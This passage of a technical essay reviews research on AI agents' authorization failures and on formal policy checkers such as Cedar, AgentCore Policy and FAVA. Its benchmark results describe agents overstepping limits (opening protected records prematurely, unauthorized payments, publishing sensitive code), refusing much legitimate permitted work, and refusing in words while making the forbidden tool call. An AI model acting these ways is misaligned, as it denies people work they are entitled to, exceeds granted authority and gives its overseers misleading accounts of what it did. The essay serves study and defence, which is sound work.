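GPT-5 leaked more when users gave ordinary instructions, stressing that the task was important and asking for a thorough message. When the user also listed places to look, the share of messages with a leak nearly doubled. Pointing an assistant to a source doesn't necessarily mean that the user, though authorized to hold it, has decided to share everything in it. An employee who points to a meeting transcript without rereading it may not know what it contains.

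The exact rates are uncertain because people disagree about what is proper to share. Human reviewers agreed with the benchmark's labels for 82.5% to 95% of the facts, depending on the comparison, so some of the 11% that GPT-5 wrongly disclosed may be facts that a reasonable colleague would have sent. A language model also judged whether each message disclosed a fact, and it matched human judgments 83% to 91% of the time. *Capable but Careless* (2026) extends this kind of test to agents that operate ordinary applications on a screen, and scores them on both what they share and what they withhold.

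## Authorization that depends on facts the agent must look up

An agent that serves many people usually has wider permissions than any one of them. Suppose the invented company gives an assistant the finance role, so that it can read all 2,000 supplier contracts, and lets the whole staff send it questions. An analyst outside finance, whom rule 2 bars from opening the contracts, asks for a summary of one. When the assistant opens the file, the file system allows the request because it comes from a principal with the finance role. The analyst gets the summary without attacking anything, and perhaps without knowing that rule 2 exists.

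A confused deputy is a program that uses its broad permissions for someone who lacks them. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) introduced the term with a story from Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time. A compiler there had permission to write files in its own directory because it kept usage statistics there. Tymshare kept its billing records in the same directory. Users could name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output, and one user named the billing file. The user did not have permission to write to that file, but the compiler did, and it overwrote the billing records.

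Hardy traced the problem to "authority stemming from two sources". The compiler had both the user's permissions and its own, and it couldn't specify which it was using. Hardy proposed using capabilities, which are tokens that identify a file and carry the right to use it. Users would give the compiler a capability for their output file, and a user with no right to the billing file couldn't provide one for that file. The contracts assistant could get a similar result by opening files with the analyst's permissions instead of its own.

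That remedy fails when permissions alone don't determine the right answer. *DeputyBench* (Zhao and Lin, 2026) gives the example of an employee asking an agent that pays invoices to pay a new recipient. Company policy allows the payment only if the recipient has passed verification, and until then the agent may not open the recipient's confidential file, which contains the bank details. An identical request from the same employee could therefore be proper on one day and improper on another. Zhao and Lin call this contextual authorization.

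Let r be the request, W the full state of the company's records, P its rules, and a an operation such as opening a file or making a payment. The operation is authorized if A(a, r, W, P) = 1 and unauthorized if it is 0. The agent can't see all of W. At time t it has only the evidence E_t that it has gathered so far, which supports one of three conclusions:

D(a, r, E_t) ∈ {allow, deny, unknown}.

While authorization is "unknown", the agent should keep looking, but only in records it is already allowed to read. If a rule restricts only making a payment, the agent can safely read everything before it decides. But when a rule also restricts reading, as need-to-know does, opening a record without authorization is itself a violation. An agent that fetches the policy and a confidential file at the same time has broken such a rule if verification turns out to have failed, even if it then refuses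 to pay.

### Three meanings of "authorized"

Two other benchmarks from late 2026 test whether agents stay within their authority, but they define that authority differently. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li et al., 2026) presents AuthorizationBench, which tests whether an agent does more than its user asked. *SudoBench* (Siu, Shi et al., 2026) tests whether an agent takes account of who gave an instruction and what the user may do.

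| Benchmark | An action is authorized if | How the agent can find out | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeputyBench | The company's rules and records permit it | Search policies and records | Completing the permitted version of a task, with no violation in either version |
| AuthorizationBench | The user's instruction covers it | Interpret the instruction, or ask the user | Completing the task without any of the oversteps listed for it |
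| SudoBench | The user's permissions cover it and the instruction comes from a trusted source | Read labels that software supplies | Carrying out the permitted version and not the forbidden one |

An action can pass one of these tests and fail another. If an employee asks which emails to delete and the agent deletes them, it breaks no company rule but does something the employee didn't ask for. If an employee tells the agent to pay an unverified recipient, the agent would violate company policy by following the instruction. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) also distinguishes a grant, which delegates part of a user's authority for a task, from an approval, which is an explicit confirmation that permits a sensitive step or extends the grant. Access to a payment tool does not count as a grant or an approval.

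The scoring differs too. DeputyBench and SudoBench give credit only if the agent handles both versions of a task correctly. If an agent handled each version correctly 77% of the time, and the two results were independent, it would pass about 59% of the pairs (0.77² ≈ 0.59). AuthorizationBench scores single runs, so an equally reliable agent would get a higher percentage on it.

### Reading too early and stopping too soon

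The main set in DeputyBench has 100 tasks, written in Chinese, on topics such as supplier payments, customer accounts and personal data. Each task is a pair of versions that differ in a record the agent has to find. In 98 of the tasks, the agent sees the same thing at the start of both versions. A server logs every read and every change, and a program scores the log, so an agent gets no credit for refusing if it has already opened the forbidden file. An agent that always refuses or always complies passes no pairs.

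Zhao and Lin tested 11 models, all at medium reasoning effort. The table's two middle columns cover the versions where the request was unauthorized, and the last two cover the versions where it was authorized. "Forbidden actions" include payments, changes, exports and disclosures.

| Model | Pairs passed | Forbidden reads only | Forbidden actions | Permitted work completed | Permitted work refused |
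|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 6.2 Astra | 59.8% | 6% | 2% | 67% | 32% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 59.3% | 34% | 0% | 92% | 7% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 54.0% | 35% | 0% | 85% | 12% |
| GPT 6.2 Sol | 45.1% | 9% | 1% | 54% | 45% |
| GPT 6 Astra | 31.8% | 15% | 8% | 53% | 47% |
| GPT 6.1 Sol | 30.8% | 17% | 8% | 52% | 47% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 27.3% | 34% | 2% | 59% | 40% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 22.5% | 36% | 2% | 56% | 43% |
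| GPT 6 Luna | 13.7% | 25% | 17% | 45% | 53% |
| Doubao-Seed-2.1-Pro | 12.0% | 26% | 36% | 63% | 32% |
| Doubao-Seed-Evolving | 10.3% | 28% | 33% | 59% | 36% |

GPT 6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon are effectively tied overall, but they fail in opposite ways. Neon never took a forbidden action, but it often opened a protected record before checking whether it was allowed to, then refused the request once it found the relevant fact. Astra rarely opened a record too early but refused almost a third of legitimate requests. On the 58 tasks that didn't restrict reading, Neon passed 94.8% of pairs and Astra 50.9%. On the 42 that did, Neon passed 10.3% and Astra 72.2%. The better choice for a company therefore depends mostly on how many of its records the agent may open only under certain conditions.

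The models committed 1,115 violations in the unauthorized versions. Of these, 78.3% were premature reads, usually at the agent's first step, and 12.4% were actions taken without enough evidence. The remaining 9.3% were wrong decisions by an agent that had already seen the deciding facts.

The GPT models can generally apply a rule but don't always look up the facts it depends on. Astra read the policy before acting in 93% of runs but reached the deciding record in only about 77%, and most of its failures on permitted work came from stopping too soon. The Gemini models looked almost everywhere and reached the deciding record in at least 97% of runs, but they looked in the wrong order.

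Some models also failed to apply the rule reliably. Once they had the necessary evidence, the four highest-scoring models avoided violations in at least 97% of unauthorized cases, but the two Doubao models, from the Chinese company ByteDance, did so in only 55% to 60%.

The absolute scores deserve little weight. Zhao and Lin chose tasks partly by how models performed on them. After seeing all the results, they replaced five of the easier tasks with five that no model had passed, which lowered every score by one to five points. The final set includes seven tasks that no model ever passed, some of which may simply be faulty. Two security experts checked a sample, but the paper doesn't report how much they agreed over the full sample chosen for review.

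The scores also depend on treating a premature read as a failure. If those reads are not counted as failures, Neon's score rises to 92.7% and Astra's to only 64.8%. No person saw the confidential file in these cases, so a premature read is less serious than sending the file to someone. But the read broke the company's rule, and it put the file's contents in the agent's working text, where they could appear in a later answer. It seems right to count a premature read as a failure, but not to give it the same weight as a fraudulent payment.

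### What happens when the prompt names the checks

A second set of tasks provides better evidence about causes. Zhao and Lin wrote 24 new tasks in English and fixed them before running any model. Twelve didn't restrict reading, and all four models in this experiment passed every pair of those. The other 12 restricted reading. The models attempted each task with the request alone and again with a checklist of about 60 words that named the relevant policy and the conditions to confirm. For the invoice, such a checklist would list consulting the payment policy and confirming that the recipient had passed verification, without giving the verification result.

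| Model | Pairs passed, request alone | Pairs passed, with the checklist |
|---|---|---|
| GPT 6.2 Astra | 86.1% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 66.7% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 58.3% | 100% |
| Doubao-Seed-2.1-Pro | 30.6% | 97.2% |

Without the checklist, the models committed 54 violations on these 12 tasks, all of them premature reads. With the checklist, they still had to find the facts and apply the rule themselves, and they nearly always did both correctly. The violations happened mostly because the models did not check whether any rule restricted a record before opening it.

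The sample is small, so Opus's improvement from 66.7% to 100% amounts to only four tasks. Only Doubao's gain remained statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons, but all four models improved, with almost no errors remaining.

The more important limitation is that Zhao and Lin didn't try a general instruction, such as "check that you are allowed to open a record before you open it", so we don't know whether the models needed the specific conditions or just a reminder. If they needed the specific conditions, someone has to work out in advance which rules apply, which is the step the models missed. A company could do that once for a routine job like paying invoices, but it would be much harder for requests that employees make once a year.

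### Doing more than the user asked

AuthorizationBench starts from 44 documented cases in which an agent exceeded its instructions. In one, a user asks an agent to diagnose a code error and consult a forum. During the test, the agent found the correct fix but also published sensitive code in a forum reply from the user's account. This resembles the unapproved forum post at Meta.

Zhang and colleagues define each task by an instruction, a list of outcomes that complete it, and a list of actions that would exceed the agent's authority. They expanded the 44 cases to 286 tasks by changing the setting, the stakes or the pressure on the agent. The test environment deliberately allowed the forbidden actions, so only the agent's own judgment could prevent them. Four models attempted every task at low and high reasoning effort in three harnesses (programs that give a model tools and run it as an agent):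 OpenHands, OpenAI's Agents SDK and Anthropic's Claude Agent SDK. The agent exceeded its authority in 1,315 of the 6,864 runs (19.2%).

| Model | Overstepped at low effort | Overstepped at high effort |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 17.0% | 13.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 16.2% | 19.6% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 19.7% | 19.6% |
| GLM 5.3 | 24.1% | 23.2% |
| All four | 19.3% | 19.1% |

On average, more reasoning made almost no difference to how often agents overstepped, but it affected two models in opposite ways. At high effort, GPT-5.6 Sol overstepped less and Claude Sonnet 5 overstepped more, and both differences are statistically significant when the three harnesses are combined. A company therefore can't assume that more reasoning will make an agent more careful about its limits. It also can't assume that an agent stayed within its limits because it completed the task, since 19.1% of the runs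 that did so also overstepped.

The paper's results don't support its conclusion that a user who delegates five tasks can expect one of them to go beyond what they authorized. Every task copies or adapts a situation in which an agent had already overstepped, and each includes something that encourages overstepping. The rate in ordinary work could be far lower. On the other hand, the judge, itself a language model, checked only for the oversteps listed for each task, so it would have missed any that nobody had anticipated.

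In 87 matched pairs of tasks, agents overstepped more often under ordinary pressures (23.5% of runs) than when someone had planted malicious instructions in the material (17.6%). The ordinary pressures included vague instructions, an urgent item just outside the task, and an approved procedure that took longer than a forbidden shortcut. Developers have put a lot of work into making models resist planted instructions, which may explain the difference. Every version of these tasks included some pressure, so the experiment can't show how much pressure increased overstepping.

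Agents overstepped in 14.0% of the runs where they asked the user a question before finishing, and in 21.6% of the runs where they didn't. This is only an association, and the timing of the questions makes it harder to interpret. In 214 of the 313 runs where the agent both asked a question and overstepped, every question came after the first overstep.

Moving those 214 runs into the other group makes the difference much larger. The agent overstepped in 99 (5%) of the 2,034 runs in which it asked before any overstep, compared with 1,216 (25%) of the other 4,830. But this comparison is biased in favor of asking, because an agent that oversteps at once has no time to ask first, while an agent that never oversteps can ask at any point. Neither comparison shows that asking prevents oversteps.

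Asking the user probably helps, at least when the user pays attention. The simulated user in the experiment answered immediately and had instructions to refuse any forbidden action the agent proposed, but a busy employee who gets repeated questions may approve one without reading it. Asking the user also can't resolve a case like the unverified recipient, because the employee who wants the payment has no authority to waive the check. The agent would have to ask whoever is responsible for verification.

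### Telling the model who gave the instruction

Agents also read documents and messages that contain instructions from people other than the user. Siu and colleagues examined four related programs for running agents and found that none gave the model a stable identifier for the user or a list of the user's permissions, so the model had to decide whether to follow an instruction without being told who gave it.

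The tests covered ten models and 135 pairs of scenarios in April and May 2026. Four models came from American companies (GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Grok 4.20 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) and six from Chinese ones (Kimi K2.6, DeepSeek V3.2, MiniMax M2.7, GLM 5.1, Qwen 3.6 Plus and MiMo v2.5 Pro). With no information about sources or permissions, the models handled both versions correctly in 5.8% of pairs. This figure doesn't measure their judgment, because the two versions were identical without that information and the models could pass only by chance.

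When the software labelled the source of each document and listed the relevant permissions, the models passed 49% of pairs. They declined 86% of unauthorized requests, up from 40% without this information. But they failed to carry out 37% to 39% of authorized requests with or without it. Software that blocked every unauthorized action would have raised the pass rate only to 63%, because the models would still have failed to carry out some authorized requests.

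Some of these failures occurred because the test stopped each run after five turns. In others, the model refused because the material was sensitive, such as personnel data, without mentioning any missing permission. Such refusals made up 22% of the 500 failures audited on authorized requests. They confuse how carefully people must handle information with who may have it. A department head entitled to a personnel file would get the same refusal as an outsider.

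### Whether the findings apply to advice

None of these benchmarks tests a model's advice on permission changes, and a model's actions can be worse than its advice. *Just Do It!?* (2025) describes an agent that had to set the permissions on a file. In its reasoning, the agent noted that "chmod 777", which gives every user of the machine full rights to the file, was insecure, and it recommended "chmod 700", which gives rights only to the owner. It then ran "chmod 777" anyway.

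Larger experiments also find gaps between what models write and what they do. In *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents*, Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026) told two older models that transfers could not exceed $1,000 and that larger sums could not be split. Without tools, Llama 3.1 never broke the rule in its answers. With a transfer tool, it broke the rule or tried to in 12% to 85% of cases, depending on how the request was worded. In one example, it refused in text to transfer $2,000, but with the tool it made two transfers of $1,000.

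The paper's abstract reports that both models complied perfectly without tools, but its results contradict this for Mistral 7B, which gave rule-breaking answers to 18% of requests framed as emergencies, the same rate at which it broke the rule with tools. The condition without tools also didn't test advice, because the model was asked to make a transfer it had no means of making, so refusing didn't affect whether the transfer happened. A fairer comparison would have had an employee ask how to make the payment.

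Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) found in *Mind the GAP* that all six models they tested sometimes refused in words while making the forbidden tool call, even when instructed to verify authorization first.

Not all models show a gap between what they judge right and what they do. In *Principled Under Pressure*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) asked small open models which of several options a person should choose, then put the models in that person's position. In about one in five scenarios, OLMo-3-7B took an action it had judged wrong, and Llama 3.1 8B showed a similar gap. Qwen2.5-7B, GPT-OSS-20B and Tulu 3, which is built on the same base model as Llama 3.1 8B, showed no detectable gap. The models reasoned before judging but had to act immediately, by giving a single letter. When OLMo and Llama were allowed to reason before acting, their actions moved closer to their judgments. The scenarios concerned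 honesty, fairness and harm more generally, not permissions.

These studies suggest that a model that oversteps as an agent may still answer correctly when asked whether a particular change is safe. But people usually ask an adviser how to make an error go away instead, which gives the model a goal, much like an agent's. Its success at judging other people's choices may not carry over to that situation, and none of these experiments tested whether it does.

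A model without tools can make only some of the mistakes seen in DeputyBench. It can't open a protected record too early, but it can answer before it has the deciding fact. Suppose employees at the invented company lose access to a folder of old contracts, and one of them asks a model how to restore access. Someone may have closed the folder by accident while moving files, or the company's lawyers may have closed it because of a dispute. Reopening the folder is good advice only in the first case, but the question, the error message and the current settings are identical in both, and only a support ticket records the reason.

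A model should search the tickets before it answers or, if it only has a chat window, ask the employee. The checklist experiment suggests an easy change to try: telling the adviser to find out who set the restriction, why, and who may lift it. This worked for agents that could look up the answers themselves, but an adviser that relies on the employee may learn only that the folder used to be open.

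In the Meta incident, the employee who followed the agent's post resembled Hardy's compiler more than the agent did, because the employee used their own authority to make a change the agent had suggested.

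## Sending permission changes through a formal checker

A company can use a formal policy checker to review a language model's proposed permission changes before they take effect. The model has to write each change as an exact edit to a policy, and the checker works out what the edit would allow.

For the analyst outside finance who needs one supplier contract, the process could run as follows:

1. Someone responsible for the contracts sets two limits. The analyst must be able to read this contract, and nobody else outside finance may read any contract.
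2. The model writes an edit to the policy instead of a paragraph of instructions.
3. The checker tests the edited policy against both limits. If the policy fails, the model receives a request that has the wrong outcome and tries again.
4. If the policy passes, the checker compares it with the one in force and describes every request whose outcome would change.
5. A person who knows who should see the contracts approves or rejects that difference.
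6. The system applies exactly the edit that this person approved.

AutoCedar, the policy-writing system described earlier, uses limits of this kind. It calls the requests that a policy must allow a floor (F) and the requests that it may allow a ceiling (C). A new policy passes if

F ⊆ Allow(new) ⊆ C.

| Proposed edit | Floor | Ceiling | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add a rule that allows the analyst to read the contract | Fails | Passes | The model learns that rule 2 still denies the request |
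| Delete rule 2 | Passes | Fails | The model receives an example of another analyst reading a contract |
| Add an exception to rule 2 for this analyst and this contract | Passes | Passes | The edit goes to a person |

Detailed feedback helps the model write policies that meet the required limits. Vatsa and colleagues gave 100 policy-writing tasks to GPT-5.5. When it saw the limits in advance and had one attempt, it met all of them on 84 tasks. It succeeded on 94 when it had more attempts and received the solver's raw error messages, and on all 100 when software turned those messages into instructions to tighten or loosen the policy.

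The comparison with the policy in force is still necessary because this ceiling would let the analyst read all 2,000 contracts, which the person reviewing the difference would notice.

### Advice that people carry out by hand

At Meta, the agent posted its advice on a forum, and an employee followed it. A checker attached to the agent's tools would have evaluated only the request to post. To catch the exposure, the company would have needed to check the employee's change.

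*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes complete mediation, which means that no tool call can take effect without passing through a point that enforces the policy. Applied to permission changes, this means that employees and agents can alter permissions only through the checker. If an administration console still lets employees change permissions directly, someone in a hurry will use it to bypass the checker.

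Suppose the setting at Meta was the sharing option on a data store, and every change to it had to pass through a checker. The checker would have shown the employee that a large group of engineers was about to gain access to company and user data, even if neither the employee nor the agent had realized that the setting affected permissions. If the employee instead changed a group's membership, the checker would have needed the membership lists as well as the policy.

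Urgent repairs sometimes need a way around the checker. A company could allow direct changes in an emergency and have software compare everyone's current access with an earlier record every ten minutes. The Meta exposure lasted nearly two hours, so even a check after the change could have shortened it considerably if it had covered the relevant setting.

### Drafting rules in AgentCore Policy

Amazon sells a service, AgentCore Policy, that covers part of this design. It controls which tools an agent may use and with what inputs. The agent's requests pass through a gateway, which denies any request that no rule allows. The service became generally available in March 2026, according to AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available*.

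Administrators can write the rules in English. AWS's *Writing policies in natural language* gives the example of a sentence allowing the user "refund-agent" to process refunds of less than $500. A language model turns the sentence into a Cedar rule that checks the username, the tool and the amount.

Software then checks the draft in two stages. It builds a list of valid tools and inputs from the tools' own descriptions, and rejects any rule that refers to something else. Next, Cedar Analysis turns each rule into a formula and looks for logical faults. The errors from both stages guide corrections to the draft. When an administrator attaches the finished rules to a gateway, the analysis also examines how they interact. AWS gives these examples of faults it can find:

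| Draft | Fault |
|---|---|
| Allow refunds for customers whose tier is both Gold and Platinum | The rule can never apply |
| Allow a discount on orders of at least 100 items, or of fewer than 100 | The rule allows every order |
| Allow Gold customers' refunds below $100, but forbid Gold and Platinum refunds below $500 | The prohibition cancels the permission |

AWS claims that this loop "significantly improves the accuracy of the generated policies" but gives no figures. The claim is plausible because similar feedback helped GPT-5.5 in the AutoCedar experiment. But AutoCedar had limits written for each task, while the checks AWS describes look for faults that would be suspicious in almost any policy. If the model wrote a refund limit of $5,000 instead of $500, the rule would pass these checks because it would use valid names, allow some refunds, deny others and conflict with no other rule.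 A comparison with the previous policy would reveal the change. AWS offers such comparisons in an open-source command-line tool but doesn't describe them as part of the drafting loop.

An administrator can also leave out a condition. In its guide, AWS warns against a rule that lets anyone with a certain administrative permission update insurance coverage, when the rule should apply only to active policies and two types of coverage. A sentence without those conditions is still clear, and a model could translate it without error, but neither the sentence nor the resulting rule would show that the conditions were missing.

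*Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (2026) adds a language model that judges whether the Cedar rules reflect the original instructions. The model might flag the $5,000, which a purely logical check would miss. However, its judgment isn't a proof, and it can't check the rules against a condition that nobody wrote down.

### Rules about a sequence of actions

Cedar decides each request without considering what the agent did before. In late July 2026, AWS released Dogwood, an open-source language that adds conditions on earlier actions. In one example from AWS's *Authoring Dogwood policies from natural language in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore*, a bank's agent may transfer money only if it has verified the caller's identity for the same account within the past 15 minutes.

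Rules like this could prevent many of the cases in DeputyBench where agents opened confidential files before checking whether they were allowed to. The gateway could keep a payment recipient's file closed until the agent had looked up the recipient and found that verification had succeeded. Someone would have to write that rule in advance, as with the checklists in that experiment. A similar rule could have blocked the unapproved forum post at Meta, but it could not have blocked the same bad advice if the engineer had approved the post.

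Small differences in a rule's wording matter when an agent makes several requests at once. InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls* describes an agent that requests three transfers of $2,000 under a $5,000 cap. If the rule adds up completed transfers, the total is still zero when each request arrives, so all three go through. If it adds up requests, the third brings the total to $6,000 and the gateway denies it.

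Counting denied requests toward a transfer limit can block legitimate transfers. AWS's authoring post includes a $50,000 cap over 12 hours that counts denied requests as well as successful ones, so one mistaken request for $60,000 would block every further transfer in that session for 12 hours.

The history covers only one session, and the program that calls the gateway chooses the session's identifier. AWS's *Temporal policies* warns that starting a new session resets the count. The cap therefore limits what an agent can transfer within one session, but not its total across sessions.

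InfoQ reports that Cedar's formal analysis doesn't support the new conditions in Dogwood, so a company can't use it to prove how an edit affects a set of rules that contains them. A partial workaround is to use conditions on past actions only in rules that forbid something. Such rules can only remove access, so the ordinary Cedar rules would still give a provable upper limit on what the whole set allows.

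### Deriving permissions from a program's code

AWS's *IAM Policy Autopilot* introduces an open-source tool that infers the permissions a program needs from its code, without using a language model. The tool finds each call to an AWS service, looks up the required permissions, and adds those that other services need to complete the call. For example, saving a file to an encrypted storage bucket can require permission to generate an encryption key, even if no key appears in the code. Coding assistants can run the tool and use its output.

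*IAM Policy Autopilot* (Filieri, Kennedy and colleagues, 2026) tested the tool on ten small applications, each written in four programming languages. The tool's policies let nine of the ten run. The tenth failed because its list of dependencies between services lacked an entry, which the developers have since added.

The researchers also asked Claude Opus 4.6 for policies that would let the applications run. With no guidance on naming resources, 25% of its policies worked. The rest often failed because they had placeholders where bucket names should have been. When the researchers told it to use a wildcard for any unknown name, it matched the tool's success rate of 90%. Adding unrelated project files to the prompt lowered these figures to 19% and 83%.

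But Claude's policies were narrower. On average, they allowed about 1.4 to 1.5 times as many actions as the application needed, compared with 2.2 to 4.4 times for Autopilot, depending on the programming language. The best combination of AWS's ready-made policies allowed 51 times as many as needed. These figures count only actions, so a policy that allows reading one bucket scores the same as one that allows reading them all.

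A further test used 12 components of a working chatbot.

| Source of the policies | Components that worked in every trial | Actions allowed, added across components |
|---|---|---|
| Policy Autopilot | 11 | 586 |
| Claude, no guidance on resources | 1 | 420 |
| Claude, told to use wildcards | 11 | 814 |
| The chatbot's developers | Already in use | 937 |

By these totals, Autopilot allowed 37% fewer permissions than the developers did, not about 60% fewer as the paper's abstract claims. The developers' total was about 60% higher than Autopilot's. One component accounts for most of the gap, and without it Autopilot allowed only 14% fewer. The comparison with Claude is also closer than the totals suggest. Claude sometimes used a wildcard that covers 148 actions, but its policies were narrower than Autopilot's for six components and wider for five.

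The tool usually can't tell which bucket a program will use, so it allows the action on every bucket. AWS therefore describes the result as a starting point that favors working software over minimal permissions.

AWS also warns that a coding assistant may alter the policy after receiving it. In the launch post's demonstration, the assistant improves one rule by limiting file uploads to a single bucket. But it also widens the logging rule from one account and region to all of them, which the post doesn't mention. The effect is probably small, because another account would normally have to grant access too. Still, the example shows why the checker should examine the final file and not the tool's original output. Filieri and colleagues didn't test the tool together with assistants.

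Autopilot's output could serve as an upper limit on the actions a program's role may perform. If an assistant responded to an error by adding permission to delete tables, but the code never deleted one, the checker would reject the edit. The check wouldn't help if the assistant had also written unnecessary deletion code. The code also doesn't show which people should see a program's results.

### Describing the difference to a reviewer

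A solver can prove that a change allows something new, but a reviewer has to understand what that is. PolicySummarizer, the tool that Vatsa and colleagues built after their round-trip experiment, divides this work between software and a model:

1. Software translates the policy into logic and builds an automaton, a simple machine that accepts exactly the requests the policy allows.
2. It extracts a pattern that matches the files in those requests. For the musician's policy, this pattern is more than 4,000 characters long.
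3. A language model simplifies the pattern. In the musician's case, it produces one short pattern for the songs and another for the lyrics.
4. Software counts how many file names match the exact pattern, the simplified one or both. If they differ too much, it discards the model's version and shows the exact one.

To describe a change, the tool does the same for the newly allowed and newly denied requests. If E is the set of names that match the exact pattern and S is the set that match the simplified one, the similarity score is

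J = |E ∩ S| / |E ∪ S|.

A score of 1 means that the patterns match the same names. The user chooses the lowest acceptable score, but accepting anything below 1 can let serious errors through. The tool counts names of up to 100 characters, and most of those names are at or near the maximum length. The musician's song pattern has 12 fixed characters and the lyrics pattern has 14, so song names have two more characters that can vary. With 95 possible characters, about 95², or 9,000, times as many names match the song pattern. A summary that omitted the lyrics folder would therefore still score about 0.9999. Vatsa and colleagues recommend requiring a score of 1 for high-assurance reviews, and this example suggests that ordinary reviews need it too.

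The model's descriptions of newly allowed files were exact in 298 of 340 cases, but in 25 they had almost nothing in common with the correct set. A reviewer can detect such failures from the count, but then has only the long pattern to rely on.

Vatsa and colleagues tested PolicySummarizer on 41 graduate students and current or former software engineers. Participants answered questions about policies from the raw text, then answered them again with the tool.

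| Task | Correct from the raw policy | Correct with PolicySummarizer |
|---|---|---|
| List everything that an overly broad policy allows | 25 (61%) | 41 (100%) |
| Name a file it allows outside the reports bucket | 29 (71%) | 35 (85%) |
| List the paths that a change opened | 18 (44%) | 39 (95%) |
| List the paths that a change closed | 16 (39%) | 38 (93%) |

The largest gain came on the last question, where the two policies were equivalent and the correct answer was "none". A solver that printed only the word "equivalent" would probably have helped about as much. The result in the first row is more relevant to over-granting. The policy there contained several restrictive statements and one that opened every bucket, and 16 people failed to describe its full scope from the text.

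Everyone used the tool second, on policies they had already studied, so some of the improvement could have come from practice. The researchers tried to estimate how much. On the question about naming a file, 12 people were wrong at first, and the number of correct answers later rose by six. If that whole gain came from practice, practice corrected half of the errors. At the same rate, correcting the 25 errors on closed paths would raise the correct answers from 16 to 28.5, well below the actual 38. This estimate is reasonable, but it assumes that practice helps equally with different questions. Giving each person different policies with and without the tool, as the Multiview study did, would have avoided the problem.

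PolicySummarizer currently describes files, not people or actions. If a change opened one folder to 300 more employees, the summary would name the folder but not the employees. The reviewer would need to know both for an exposure like Meta's.

### Most permission changes should widen access

Legitimate grants also widen access, so a checker that flags every new permission will constantly raise false alarms. Reviewers may then approve changes without reading them. AWS mentions "approval fatigue" as a reason not to rely on people to approve everything an agent does.

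A ceiling can remove many of these alarms. The company could let software approve routine changes that stay within the limits and send a person only those that affect sensitive data. The reviewer also needs a description of the change instead of a warning. "One analyst can read one contract" and "300 analysts can read 2,000 contracts" both describe wider access, but a reviewer would decide differently about them.

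A request form could supply tighter limits. The employee would name the person, file, action and end date, and the file's owner would approve the request. An ordinary program could turn the form into a floor and a ceiling, then accept any edit that grants exactly what the owner approved. For simple policies, the program could also write the edit, so the company wouldn't need a language model, as the Verifiable Synthesis Paradox suggests. A model would be more useful when many overlapping rules make the right edit hard to find.

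These measures reduce the number of reviews, but some reviewers will still approve a broad change carelessly. None of the evaluations above measured how many changes a checker would send to reviewers in an ordinary company, or how carefully they would read them after the first hundred.

### A checker can prove the wrong rule

If a model mistranslates a requirement into a limit, the checker will enforce the mistake. On the 200 tasks with an independent reference, AutoCedar finished 197 policies, and all of them passed their checks. Nineteen still differed from the reference, always because the limits were wrong. In 17 of the 19, the floor included requests that the reference denied, so the checker required the policy to grant too much.

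The paper's main example contains a similar problem. A musician wants the band and "the producer" to be able to download an album. The model's rule lets anyone marked as a producer download it, including producers who worked only on other people's albums. A second model approved this reading, and the policy passed all seven checks. Vatsa and colleagues later use this rule to show how a reviewer could correct one sentence without redoing the rest.

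The same weakness affects systems that check an agent's actions as it works. *FAVA* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to turn instructions and other evidence into a permission graph, which records what data an agent uses, where the data may go and which steps must come first. An SMT solver then decides whether each action is allowed. The researchers report that 90.5% of decisions were correct across 801 cases, but results vary greatly between test sets.

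| Test set | Legitimate cases allowed | Correct decisions | Correct if it blocked everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| OctoBench | 1 of 16 | 90.8% | 92.6% |
| OpenAgentSafety | 2 of 56 | 84.4% | 84.4% |
| ActPlane, public cases | 15 of 15 | 100% | 57.1% |
| ActPlane, recorded actions | 76 of 76 | 100% | 60.0% |

On OctoBench and OpenAgentSafety, FAVA did no better than a program that blocks everything. It let through only seven forbidden cases in total but wrongly blocked 69 legitimate ones. In one of the wrongly blocked cases, an agent wrote an apology that quoted a user's offensive remark, and FAVA flagged the quotation as new abuse. The benchmark of recorded actions supplied evidence that identified the violations, which makes the perfect score there less impressive.

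The researchers trace the errors to the model's extraction of facts, not to the solver. The solver usually took less than a thousandth of a second, but its precision couldn't make up for missing or mistaken facts. FAVA also blocks ambiguous cases by design, which helps explain the many false blocks.

The best protection is to have someone other than the policy-writing model set the limits, or at least review them in a form they understand. Dogwood's authoring tool returns each rule beside the sentence it came from, though AWS acknowledges that validation can't confirm the rule means what its author intended. *Extracting Next Generation Access Control Policies from Natural Language Using LLMs* uses back-translation, which turns the formal rule back into ordinary language for comparison. A concrete question may work even better. Asking the musician whether another album's producer should be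 able to download these songs would expose the mistake, and the musician wouldn't need to know Cedar to answer.

### Purpose and need-to-know

The checker can prove that an edit lets an auditor read a supplier's contracts, but not that the auditor needs to read them. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* makes a similar distinction. Software can check that a person has delegated authority to an agent and that the agent's credentials expire, but it is much harder to formalize whether the delegation reflects what the person meant or whether the expiry date fits the task.

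If a company keeps a record of current audits, a rule can let finance employees read a supplier's contracts only while they are assigned to audit that supplier. The checker can then prove that no edit opens the contracts to anyone without an assignment, although a false or outdated assignment would still satisfy the rule.

Controlling what people can infer from several permitted files is harder. The paper describes this as the most difficult of its requirements to formalize, because software can track which sources contributed to an answer but not what the answer reveals. Someone who understands the subject still has to decide whether to allow combinations of records like the fuel, hotel and leave entries in the earlier military example.

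### Access outside the policy files

A company may check every policy edit and still expose data through a sharing link, a new group member or a file moved into an open folder. The tools described here have similar gaps. IAM Policy Autopilot writes policies for programs' roles but not for the storage buckets those programs use, and AgentCore Policy controls only requests that pass through its gateway.

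The company can treat these changes as permission changes too. Before adding someone to a group, software would work out what that person could open with and without the membership. Before moving a folder, it would compare who could read the files in the old and new locations. Multiview's method of replaying requests shows that these comparisons don't always require a complete logical model.

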